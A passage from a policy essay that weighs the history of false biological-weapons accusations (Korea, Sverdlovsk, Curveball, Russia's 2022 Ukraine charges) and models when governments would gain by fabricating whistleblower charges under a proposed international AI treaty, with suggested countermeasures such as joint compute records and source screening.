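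Lentzos read the members' statements for *Biological weapon allegations* and found that 42 of the 89 members that attended rejected the charge. Eight other governments supported the consultation or thought Russia's questions needed answers, but only Russia alleged a violation. The meeting ended without agreement. In October Russia became the first state to use Article VI, and asked the Security Council to set up a commission made up of the Council's 15 members. A UN official told the Council that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

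On 2 November China and Russia voted for the commission, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and ten members abstained. The UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022) records their reasons. Mexico said that Russia had not supplied credible evidence and that a party to the war should not sit on the commission. Norway abstained to avoid setting a bad precedent for honest complaints.

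Ukraine could do little to satisfy Russia. The Trench reports that after the invasion, Ukrainian scientists followed World Health Organization advice to destroy germs, and Russia cited the destruction as proof that the scientists were hiding something. A company that deletes its training logs on schedule could face the same accusation. Russia had also accused Georgia over a laboratory in Tbilisi. Georgia opened the laboratory to foreign experts in 2018, but Russia declined the invitation.

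Few governments believed Russia, which supports the view that easily made charges lose their force. But Russian allegations still took up more than three hours of the convention's review conference later in 2022 and contributed to a stunted final document, according to Sundelson, who analysed recordings and transcripts.

### Insiders who told the truth

While the Soviet Union was accusing others, it had a large biological weapons programme of its own. From the early 1970s, much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug company. The programme stayed hidden for almost two decades, despite some signs of it. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, later wrote that the military had never intended to stop the programme.

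In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military plant, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, the yellow rain sceptic, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 he led a team to the city. The team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day. Local pathologists had also kept tissue samples hidden from the security police. The American charge was true, but it took 13 years and a change of government to prove it.

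Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Leningrad institute in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons network, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described the network and its work on plague that antibiotics could not cure. British and American officials questioned him and confronted the Soviet leadership in private. Their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but the Soviet hosts denied everything and kept them out of some areas. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

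That year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, defected to the United States. He later said he had personally developed three versions of a weapon using tularemia, a bacterial disease, according to Mother Jones' *How U.S. Bioweapons in Ukraine Became Russia's New Big Lie*. Before defecting, he had visited American sites and recognised that the United States didn't have the secret programme his government alleged. A government that dismissed all insiders would have ignored both men, and it would not have learned the full extent of the Soviet programme from the 1991 visits alone.

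### An insider who lied

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, the Iraqi exile known as Curveball, told German intelligence that he had worked on truck-mounted laboratories that made biological agents. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented this claim to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. Days later, inspectors visited the site he had described and found a wall across the route the trucks supposedly took. Because the laboratories were said to be mobile, this could not rule out that they were somewhere else. Janabi admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story.

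An accusation of covert AI training could take the same form, because a state can move a saved model from one data center to another and continue a run there. The governments that received Pasechnik and Alibek knew who they were and could question them for as long as they needed. The American government relied on Curveball more than any other government did, but had very little direct access to him. A treaty body should therefore demand access to the source, and give an accusation little weight if the accuser refuses.

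How much doubt should an investigator tolerate? A comment in *Weapons of war or ravages of nature* (1992) notes that a strict standard of proof lets violators escape, while a loose one condemns innocent states, and that nobody can minimise both errors at once. Let p be the probability that a charge is true, M the cost of ignoring a true charge, and I the cost of investigating a false one. An investigation is worthwhile if

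p × M > (1 − p) × I.

If ignoring a true charge would be 20 times as harmful as investigating a false one, investigators should look into any charge with more than about a 5% chance of being true. Dismissing every insider would therefore be a bad policy even if only one in ten were telling the truth. A penalty needs much stronger evidence than an investigation, because punishing an innocent state does far more harm than inspecting it.

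### Does weak verification attract false charges?

The cases differ in what the accusers alleged and in how much they relied on insiders:

| Charge | What the accuser alleged | Insider testimony | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean War | Attacks | Confessions by prisoners | Accusers refused it |
| AIDS | Creation of a disease | Anonymous letter | None, but virology refuted the story |
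| Yellow rain | Attacks | A defector, alongside refugees | UN experts could not enter Laos or Cambodia |
| Cuba | Attack | None | No field investigation |
| Curveball | Secret production | His own account | Inspectors visited the site |
| Ukraine | Secret military work | None | Security Council declined to investigate |

Most of these charges concerned attacks or outbreaks, which have visible effects, such as sick villagers or dying crops. Covert training has no visible victims, although an unexpectedly good AI model could similarly prompt a charge. The two charges of secret work are the closest to an accusation of covert training, and only Curveball's relied on an insider.

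Every charge except Curveball's still has defenders or took years to settle. That is good evidence that accusations are hard to dispose of when verification is weak, but much weaker evidence that weak verification causes false accusations, because other things could explain the record. Disease frightens people in a way that a training run probably doesn't. Most accusers were addressing newspaper readers or voters, who couldn't check the evidence. The Soviet Union or Russia made or promoted three of the six charges, so much of the record may reflect one government's habits. In every case but Cuba's, the accuser was fighting a war, preparing for one, or engaged in the Cold War.

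The Korean War germ warfare charges came twenty years before the Biological Weapons Convention, so they did not depend on that treaty's lack of inspectors. The accusers also kept independent investigators away from their evidence. According to Leitenberg, China had also accused the United States of using chemical weapons on ten occasions in the spring of 1951, but the germ charges became the worldwide campaign. That might be because germs leave less evidence, or because the Chinese remembered Japan's germ attacks on China.

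A better comparison is Russia's accusation in October 2022, made while it was also pressing the biological charge, that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material. Ukraine invited the IAEA, whose inspectors visited three sites, and on 3 November the agency reported no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. The day before, the Security Council had rejected an investigation of the biological charge. Both charges involved the same countries and the same war, but inspectors answered the nuclear one in under two weeks, while nobody investigated the biological one. The prospect of inspection had not, however, deterred Russia from making the nuclear charge.

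### What a fair comparison would need

To compare accusations about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, researchers would start with every accusation that one government made against another over a fixed period, including those in confidential letters. Famous cases would be as poor a sample as Beri and Baker's notable whistleblowers. Researchers would then divide the number of false accusations by the number of state-years (treaty members multiplied by years covered). They would also record who made each accusation, whether it alleged use or production, and whether an insider was the source.

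Deciding which charges were false is harder. Suppose rivals made 20 false accusations against members of the chemical weapons treaty and 20 against members of the biological one. If 16 of the chemical accusations were proven false but only five of the biological ones were, a count of proven falsehoods would make it look as if the chemical treaty attracted about three times as many false accusations. The worse a treaty's verification, the more false charges researchers would have to list as unresolved. They could report a range, counting none of the unresolved charges as false at one end and all of them at the other, but for biological weapons that range would be very wide.

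Comparing one government's accusations across weapon types, as the Russian charges of 2022 allow, would remove differences between governments. But a single pair of charges can't show a general pattern, and researchers would need dozens. Old archives would help them find charges and establish which were lies, but the Soviet documents on Korea didn't emerge until 1998, and inspectors for the chemical weapons treaty only started work in 1997.

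## Are AI treaty parties a more attractive target for false accusations?

The record of past accusations is too patchy to show whether weak verification attracts liars. It is still possible to work out what a government would gain and risk by inventing a charge under each kind of treaty. A rival comes out ahead by fabricating one when

p × B > c + q × L.

- p is the chance that the charge has the effect the rival wants, such as an inspection, a shutdown or a sanction. (Earlier formulas used p for the probability of guilt.)
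- B is what that effect is worth to the rival.
- c is the cost of making the charge.
- q is the chance that other governments find out that the rival made it up.
- L is what the rival loses if they do.

A rival that only wants to see inside a data center can succeed if other governments think its accusation is worth checking, even if they don't believe it.

### How the draft treaty handles accusations

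The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published its draft treaty in two versions. One accompanies a 2025 book which argues that superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. *Article X* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version sets these rules for challenge inspections:

- Any party may request an inspection. The treaty body needs "credible information" about dangerous AI activities, and a majority of its Executive Council must approve.
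- The accused state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
- Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors.
- Inspectors may carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless a majority of the Council changes the limit.

The version by Scher and colleagues has nearly the same rules, but the Council must approve an inspection by consensus. Article X does not stop an accused member from voting, so the United States and China, the Council's first two members, could each block an inspection of itself. A majority rule would make no difference while the Council has two members, because both would still have to agree. Under this version, a false accusation could embarrass China but could not force it to admit inspectors. An accusation against a smaller country could lead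 to an inspection if the United States and China agreed.

Neither version of Article X penalises a government for requesting an inspection in bad faith. The whistleblower protections cover only people who report "in good faith", so an engineer who lied would not be protected, but the government behind him would face no penalty. In Scher and colleagues' version, a party can complain to the Council about another party's non-compliance, but Articles X to XII, which cover inspections, disputes and the use of force, do not make a malicious request a violation. The Council's power to punish a state for misusing force under the treaty does not extend to misusing an accusation. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out its weak provision that an abusive accuser may have to pay part of the cost.

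Both versions also let whistleblowers stay anonymous and make it a violation to reveal their identities without authorisation. Honest engineers need this protection, but it would also help a rival conceal a fake whistleblower. The protections apply to anyone who reports to the treaty body "or a Party". A rival government could therefore receive a report from its own planted source, and the treaty would oblige others to protect him until someone showed he was lying.

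### What a rival could gain

An inspection could reveal the accused's secrets. In Scher and colleagues' version of the treaty, the parties inspect each other using their own capabilities, including their intelligence agencies. The technical body also passes everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Inspectors may tell the Council only what is relevant to the treaty, and the accused can reject an inspector it suspects of spying, but an experienced engineer who spends a day in a rival's best data center will remember its layout. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that states may more easily trust a third party to inspect them in good faith than a rival that might be trying to steal information.

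A false charge could also delay lawful work. Under Article VII of Scher and colleagues' version, operators must switch off their chips if the technical body decides that its methods can't give enough assurance about how the chips are being used. An accuser could trigger this without proving a forbidden training run. A supposed insider could claim that colleagues had found a way to fool the power sensors, and the technical body might then doubt its readings at every site that uses them. At $2 per chip-hour, switching off 100,000 H100s for a month costs about $144 million in lost computing. If the accuser were a rival country, its companies would gain a month on their competitors.

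A state that wanted to leave the treaty could use a false charge as its excuse. Article XV of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version lets a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. But the party must give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and spend that time helping the treaty body certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. A government that wanted to leave to train larger models would therefore gain little from an excuse, unless it also planned to ignore the notice period.

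The most dangerous use of a false charge would be to justify an attack. Article XII of Scher and colleagues' version allows a state to act on "credible evidence" that another is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The accusing state may sabotage computers, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb data centers. The other parties promise not to retaliate if the attack meets the treaty's requirements. The Council reviews each action, but the draft doesn't require its approval beforehand. Scher and colleagues included these rules partly to prevent states from misusing force, and states already attack each other without any treaty's permission. Still, a government already planning an attack could use an engineer's convincing but false account to justify it.

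Finally, a rival could gain from making people doubt all insiders. Each forgery that investigators expose makes the next genuine engineer less believable. A rival that is itself cheating benefits from this even when its own forgery fails. If D is the value to the rival of that doubt, fabrication pays when

p × B > c + q × (L − D).

If D is larger than L, the risk of exposure no longer deters the rival. D is probably negative for a government that complies with the treaty, because that government needs insiders in other countries to warn it about cheating.

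### Comparing the three kinds of treaty

The ratings in this table are judgments based on the cases and technical evidence in earlier sections, since nobody has measured any of these terms.

| Term | Nuclear treaties | Chemical weapons treaty | AI treaty like the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of the wanted effect | Low for a named site, which swipe samples can clear; moderate if the accuser names no site | Moderate, since few votes can stop an inspection, though residues can help clear a named site | Moderate to high for known chips without joint records; low if the accused can veto an inspection |
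| B, value of the effect | Moderate: military secrets, a pretext for sanctions or war | Low to moderate: mostly companies' trade secrets, plus political damage | High: secrets of leading AI companies, lost computing time, an excuse for sabotage |
| c, cost of the charge | Low for a government | Low for a government | Low for a government |
| q, chance of exposure | High if the accuser hands over documents or names a site | Moderate to high for a named site | Low if the source is hidden and the charge vague; higher with joint records |
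| L, loss if exposed | Mostly reputation | Reputation, and perhaps part of the inspection's cost | Reputation, and the risk of false charges in return |

Whether a false charge is worthwhile can depend much more on the chance of exposure than on the cost of forgery. Suppose a rival values a month's shutdown of 100,000 H100s at the full $144 million, and a false charge has a 10% chance of causing it. The charge is then worth $14.4 million on average. If the operation costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of exposure, the rival gains on average unless exposure would cost it more than $67 million. If AI tools made the forgery free, that threshold would rise only to $72 million. If the operation still cost $1 million but the chance of exposure were 80%, the threshold would fall to about $17 million.

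Governments could afford to invent insiders long before AI could forge a staff badge, so cheap forgery matters less to them than to a prankster or someone hoping for a reward. If AI treaty parties are more attractive targets, it is because an accuser could gain more and would be harder to expose.

The history of American and Soviet nuclear treaties is consistent with this. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes several Russian accusations against the United States as relatively minor or tenuous. In 2001, for example, Russia disputed whether the Americans had destroyed enough stages of one type of missile. It also claimed that American drones counted as banned cruise missiles. Under the two countries' other ratified treaties, each accused the other of breaking rules, for instance by building forbidden radars, but neither alleged massive cheating. Reagan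 did accuse the Soviet Union of breaking the central limits of SALT II, but the United States had not ratified that treaty, so it was never in force.

Satellites and inspectors would have made a large false accusation risky under these treaties. Both governments also wanted most of the treaties to last, and each could have answered a false charge with one of its own. Those political restraints would also apply to an AI treaty between the United States and China. If the US government invented a secret training run in China, it would have to expect a Chinese engineer to come forward with a false claim about one in Texas.

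An AI treaty party therefore looks like a more attractive target for false accusations than a party to a nuclear or chemical treaty, but only if two conditions hold. First, the accusation has to concern either known chips whose use the parties didn't jointly record or a hidden cluster that the accuser doesn't locate. Second, either the accused can't veto the response, or the accuser wants something a veto can't stop, such as bad publicity for the accused.

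### Would governments stop believing insiders?

The main objection to this conclusion is that governments would discount accusations that are so easy to make. If p fell far enough, fabricating them would no longer benefit the accuser.

Suppose that 5% of the states under a treaty are cheating, that a cheating state has a 30% chance of being reported by an insider, and that an innocent state has a 3% chance of being falsely reported. Of 1,000 states, 50 would be cheating and 15 of those would be reported, while about 28 of the 950 innocent states would be falsely reported. Someone who knew only that a state had been reported should think it about 34% likely that the state was cheating.

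Now suppose fabrication becomes more common, and the chance that an innocent state faces a false report rises to 15%. There are now about 142 false reports alongside the 15 true ones, so the same report should raise suspicion to only about 10%.

The discount limits the number of false reports but doesn't reduce it to zero. Suppose the Council acts only on charges it considers at least 20% likely to be true. Reports meet that standard as long as innocent states have less than about a 6% chance of facing a false one. Above that rate, the Council stops acting and liars have less reason to lie. As false reports become rarer, reports in general become more believable, and the incentive to lie returns. The number of false reports would tend to settle near the highest level at which the Council still acted on them.

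The effect of the discount also depends on what the rival wants. A 10% suspicion is too low to justify a penalty. But if ignoring a true charge does ten times as much harm as investigating a false one, the earlier rule sets the threshold for an investigation at about 9%, which the discounted report still meets. The discount would therefore protect an innocent state from a rival that wants sanctions, but a rival that wants to send an engineer into that state's data center might still succeed.

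If inspections expose valuable secrets, though, investigating an innocent state does more harm, and the standard for investigating should be higher. If missing a violation does five times as much harm as investigating an innocent state, investigators should act only when the probability of a violation is above 17%, and the discounted report would fall short. Inspections that expose fewer secrets would let the treaty body investigate more weak reports and give a rival less reason to invent them.

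### Learning from reports that nobody can verify

A government can't simply take the number of reports as a measure of cheating. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a principal who can intervene, an agent who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who may report the agent. The principal cannot verify the report, and the agent can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

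If the principal intervenes only when the monitor reports, the agent can infer from any intervention that the monitor reported him. The agent's threat is then very effective, and the monitor stays quiet. A principal who responds too readily to reports therefore stops receiving them, and can't tell whether the agent is behaving well or his threats are working. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's solution is for the principal to intervene after only some reports, and sometimes without one, so that the agent can't be sure whether the monitor reported him.

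Suppose that treaty inspectors visit a data center in 60% of cases after a report and in 10% of cases without one. The state that owns the data center thinks there is a 5% chance that an employee has reported it. If inspectors arrive, that probability rises only to 24%. If inspectors came only after reports, the state would be certain that an employee had reported it and would start looking for that person.

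Making inspections partly random would also reduce what a rival gains from a planted allegation. The allegation would raise the chance of an inspection from 10% to 60%, instead of from zero to 100%, so its effect would be half as large. An inspection would also do less damage to the accused state's reputation if everyone knew that some inspections were random. The drawback is that the treaty body would ignore some true reports and use some of its 20 annual inspections on sites that nobody has reported.

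The model is a limited guide to treaties because it has a single monitor reporting on one agent, and no rival government that invents extra monitors. An accused state can't retaliate against an invented source, so threats silence only genuine insiders. If many insiders stay silent, a larger share of the reports that do arrive will be false. In the earlier example, if threats cut the chance of a true report from 30% to 10% while the chance of a false report against an innocent state stayed at 3%, a report would raise suspicion only to 15%, instead of 34%.

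### Who gains when governments discount insiders

An innocent state gains directly, because a planted allegation does it less harm. A state that really is cheating gains too. Suppose again that the Council acts only on charges it considers at least 20% likely. When false reports are rare, a cheating state has a 30% chance that an insider's report will lead to action. When they are common, the report no longer meets the 20% threshold, and that risk disappears. The cheating state can dismiss the report without refuting it, by saying that a rival planted the insider and pointing to the last three supposed insiders who turned out to be made up.

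A cheating state could plant fake insiders to make false accusations against it. It might release a clumsy forgery alleging covert training at a data center where there is none, wait for investigators to expose it, and complain publicly. A real engineer who later described the actual covert site would then seem to be part of the same campaign. This trick would take little effort, and the state would control how the forgery failed.

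The limit on inspections, meant to protect innocent states from harassment, creates a similar opportunity for a cheating state. A friendly government could use up the year's 20 inspections by requesting them at innocent sites in that state. The plan could fail, because the Council must approve each request and can raise the limit.

Beri and Baker argue that an international whistleblower programme could discourage cheating by making discovery more likely. That works only if other governments act on the reports. If they stop acting, more states may cheat. In the example above, if the share of cheating states doubled from 5% to 10%, a report would raise the probability that the accused state was cheating to 18%, even with false reports common. Governments would therefore discount reports less as cheating spread, but only after their discounting had allowed more of it.

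False accusations most hurt states that comply and rely on insiders elsewhere to warn them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that countries with weak intelligence agencies could rely on stronger ones, so that a third country might trust the United States to watch China and China to watch the United States. This works badly if both are known to plant allegations, because the third country would have to decide which superpower was lying with little evidence of its own.

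### Suspicious governments, press leaks and smaller runs

A government that already distrusts the accused may believe a charge even when false reports are common. Suppose a government thinks it 40% likely, rather than 5%, that China is cheating. A report would raise this to 87% if false reports were rare and to 57% if they were common. Such suspicion might be normal in a Council of two rivals.

Some politicians would repeat the charge whether or not they believed it. Daley gives an example from the debate over banning nuclear tests. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, but how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of evasion was unacceptable. Splitting a training run among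 several companies is a similar technical possibility. If an engineer claimed to have helped do it, opponents of an AI treaty would have a specific story and a strong reason to repeat it.

Leaks to the press avoid the treaty's procedures. A newspaper can publish an accusation without a Council vote, and it will protect its source's identity. The leak can then help a formal request, because Council members will have read the story before they vote.

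Treaty parties could mistake two reports from the same source for independent evidence. In the example with few false reports, one report raises suspicion from 5% to 34%, and a second independent report would raise it to 84%. If a newspaper and a government both rely on the same invented engineer, the second report adds no evidence and suspicion should stay at 34%. A treaty body could prevent this mistake by finding out where each report came from, but the newspaper and the government would both have reasons to refuse to reveal their source.

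A rival that leaks a story to the press loses control over who examines it, and reporters can check details that a government would prefer to keep vague. The food-delivery hoax collapsed because a reporter asked for more proof. A leak is therefore good for causing a short scandal, but a secret briefing is better for keeping a suspicion alive for years.

As algorithms improve, a treaty may need to lower its compute threshold to cover smaller training runs, which would probably increase a false accuser's advantage. At the speed assumed earlier, 100 H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP in 29 days. If the threshold fell to that level, the owner of 100,000 H100s would have to account for all but about 0.008% of a year's computing to rule out a violation, which is far beyond current methods.

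A ban on research would make false accusations even harder to refute than a ban on training. The draft treaty restricts both training and research that would make training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis finding that about half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Scher considers clusters this small effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find all of them. A state accused of secretly developing a better training method would therefore have almost no evidence to show inspectors in its defense.

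AI may also reduce the number of witnesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that automation could shrink the teams of hundreds that now develop large models, though people would probably still build data centers and lead organisations. If AI agents did most of the engineering, an accuser could plausibly say that only five people knew about a covert training run. Interviews with hundreds of other employees would do little to refute that claim.

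Accusations of smaller violations should also be discounted more heavily, since everyone could see that they were easier to invent. That would protect innocent states, but the treaty could then no longer use insiders to detect the very violations that machines can't. A high compute threshold avoids part of this problem by permitting small training runs, but it also permits whatever dangers those runs create.

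### Rules that would change the incentives

Treaty negotiators could make fabrication less attractive by changing terms in the inequality. The next table returns to the example of a month's shutdown, with the rival losing $20 million if other governments expose the lie. Each row changes only the terms listed. The figures are invented to show how the rules work, and the rules could rank differently with other figures.

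| Rule | What changes | Rival's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty as written | p = 10%, B = $144 million, c = $1 million, q = 20%, L = $20 million | +$9.4 million |
| Joint records kept in advance | p falls to 3%, q rises to 60% | −$8.7 million |
| Screening of sources | p falls to 7%, c rises to $3 million, q rises to 30% | +$1.1 million |
| Costs for abuse | L rises to $50 million | +$3.4 million |
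| Rewards only for confirmed reports | Nothing, for a government | +$9.4 million |
| No shutdown on a report alone | B falls to $40 million | −$1.0 million |

Records kept in advance help most in this example for two reasons. If the treaty body has done compute accounting since the treaty began, an innocent state can answer a charge about known chips before the rival gets what it wants. The records can also contradict the engineer's story, which makes exposure of the false charge more likely. They would help much less against a charge of a hidden cluster.

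Negotiators could also have the treaty body respond to any accusation by first ordering the accused state to preserve its logs and saved data from the alleged period, before any inspection. The order would expose no secrets, so a rival would gain little from triggering it with a false accusation, and an innocent state would keep the evidence it needed to defend itself. The treaty body would have to issue the order before routine deletion destroyed that evidence.

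**Screening** means that the treaty body examines a source before it acts on the report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that employees could see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. This is mainly meant to help honest whistleblowers, but it would also make fake ones harder to invent. Inspectors would already know many of the people who worked at a site, so a stranger who claimed to have spent three years there would have to explain why no inspector had met him. A genuine engineer on a secret project might also have missed those meetings, so not having met an inspector would be suspicious but not conclusive.

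Screening takes time, and the draft treaty allows very little. Scher and colleagues' Article XI gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The notes to Article XI (Dispute Resolution) in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version suggest that five days may be too long. Scher and colleagues want the Council to rule fast enough that states will wait for its decision before attacking anyone. But the IAEA needed about a month to expose the forged Niger documents, even though they were badly made. Judging a source could take longer than preserving the logs or even visiting a site. A treaty could therefore have logs preserved and sites visited within days, and delay penalties until investigators had finished assessing the source.

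Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. The judge could see the evidence in private and question the source, which might persuade an honest government to share evidence it would never show a Council of rivals. But the two superpowers would have to agree on the judge, and either could delay the appointment.

Technical claims need a different kind of screening. If an engineer says that his colleagues fooled the power sensors, investigators could try his method on the same equipment. Daley proposes that governments test ways of evading monitoring before disputes arise, using assumptions they have agreed on and researchers who disclose their funding. For sensitive methods, a trusted panel could publish its conclusions without the details. These tests would give a treaty body some idea of which claims were technically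 possible, so a false accuser would have to invent a claim consistent with the results.

Penalties for abuse increase L, but only if somebody can prove that the accuser lied and wasn't deceived itself. A treaty could avoid the question of intent by making the accuser pay for every inspection that finds nothing. But an inspection can miss a real training run, so honest accusers would sometimes pay too, and the cost would burden small countries much more than the United States or China.

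Limiting the number of inspections each country can request would be fairer than charging a fee. For example, each party could have a few requests a year and lose one for each accusation that inspectors disproved. It would lose none for unresolved accusations, so honest accusers would not be penalized for the treaty's weak verification. Dishonest accusers would respond by making accusations that nobody could disprove, so the Council would still need to refuse requests that did not specify a site, date or quantity of chips.

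Paying rewards only for confirmed reports would affect individuals' incentives. Scher points to the American SEC's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Somebody who invented a training run would earn nothing unless investigators wrongly confirmed it. An honest engineer might also earn nothing, because investigators often couldn't confirm a true report. A sanctioned state might refuse to pay, so other parties might have to fund the rewards. Larger rewards would also need tougher punishment for liars, as in Buccirossi and colleagues' model.

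Negotiators could reduce B by limiting what a single report can trigger. The treaty could require independent evidence before anyone had to switch off chips, and employ inspectors who did not work for the accuser. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, give another reason to limit punishment. They model a powerful person who may abuse several subordinates, and find that very heavy punishment can make the subordinates' reports almost uninformative and abuse common. One of their remedies is milder punishment.

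The result depends partly on each victim knowing only about their own case. An abuser who faces heavy punishment picks fewer victims, so a real victim can expect less support from others. This mechanism would be weaker under an AI treaty, because engineers on the same training run would all have seen it and could support each other. But a rival would still gain far more from a false report if a single unconfirmed report could lead to sanctions, the loss of a country's chips or an air strike than if it led to a request for one month's logs.
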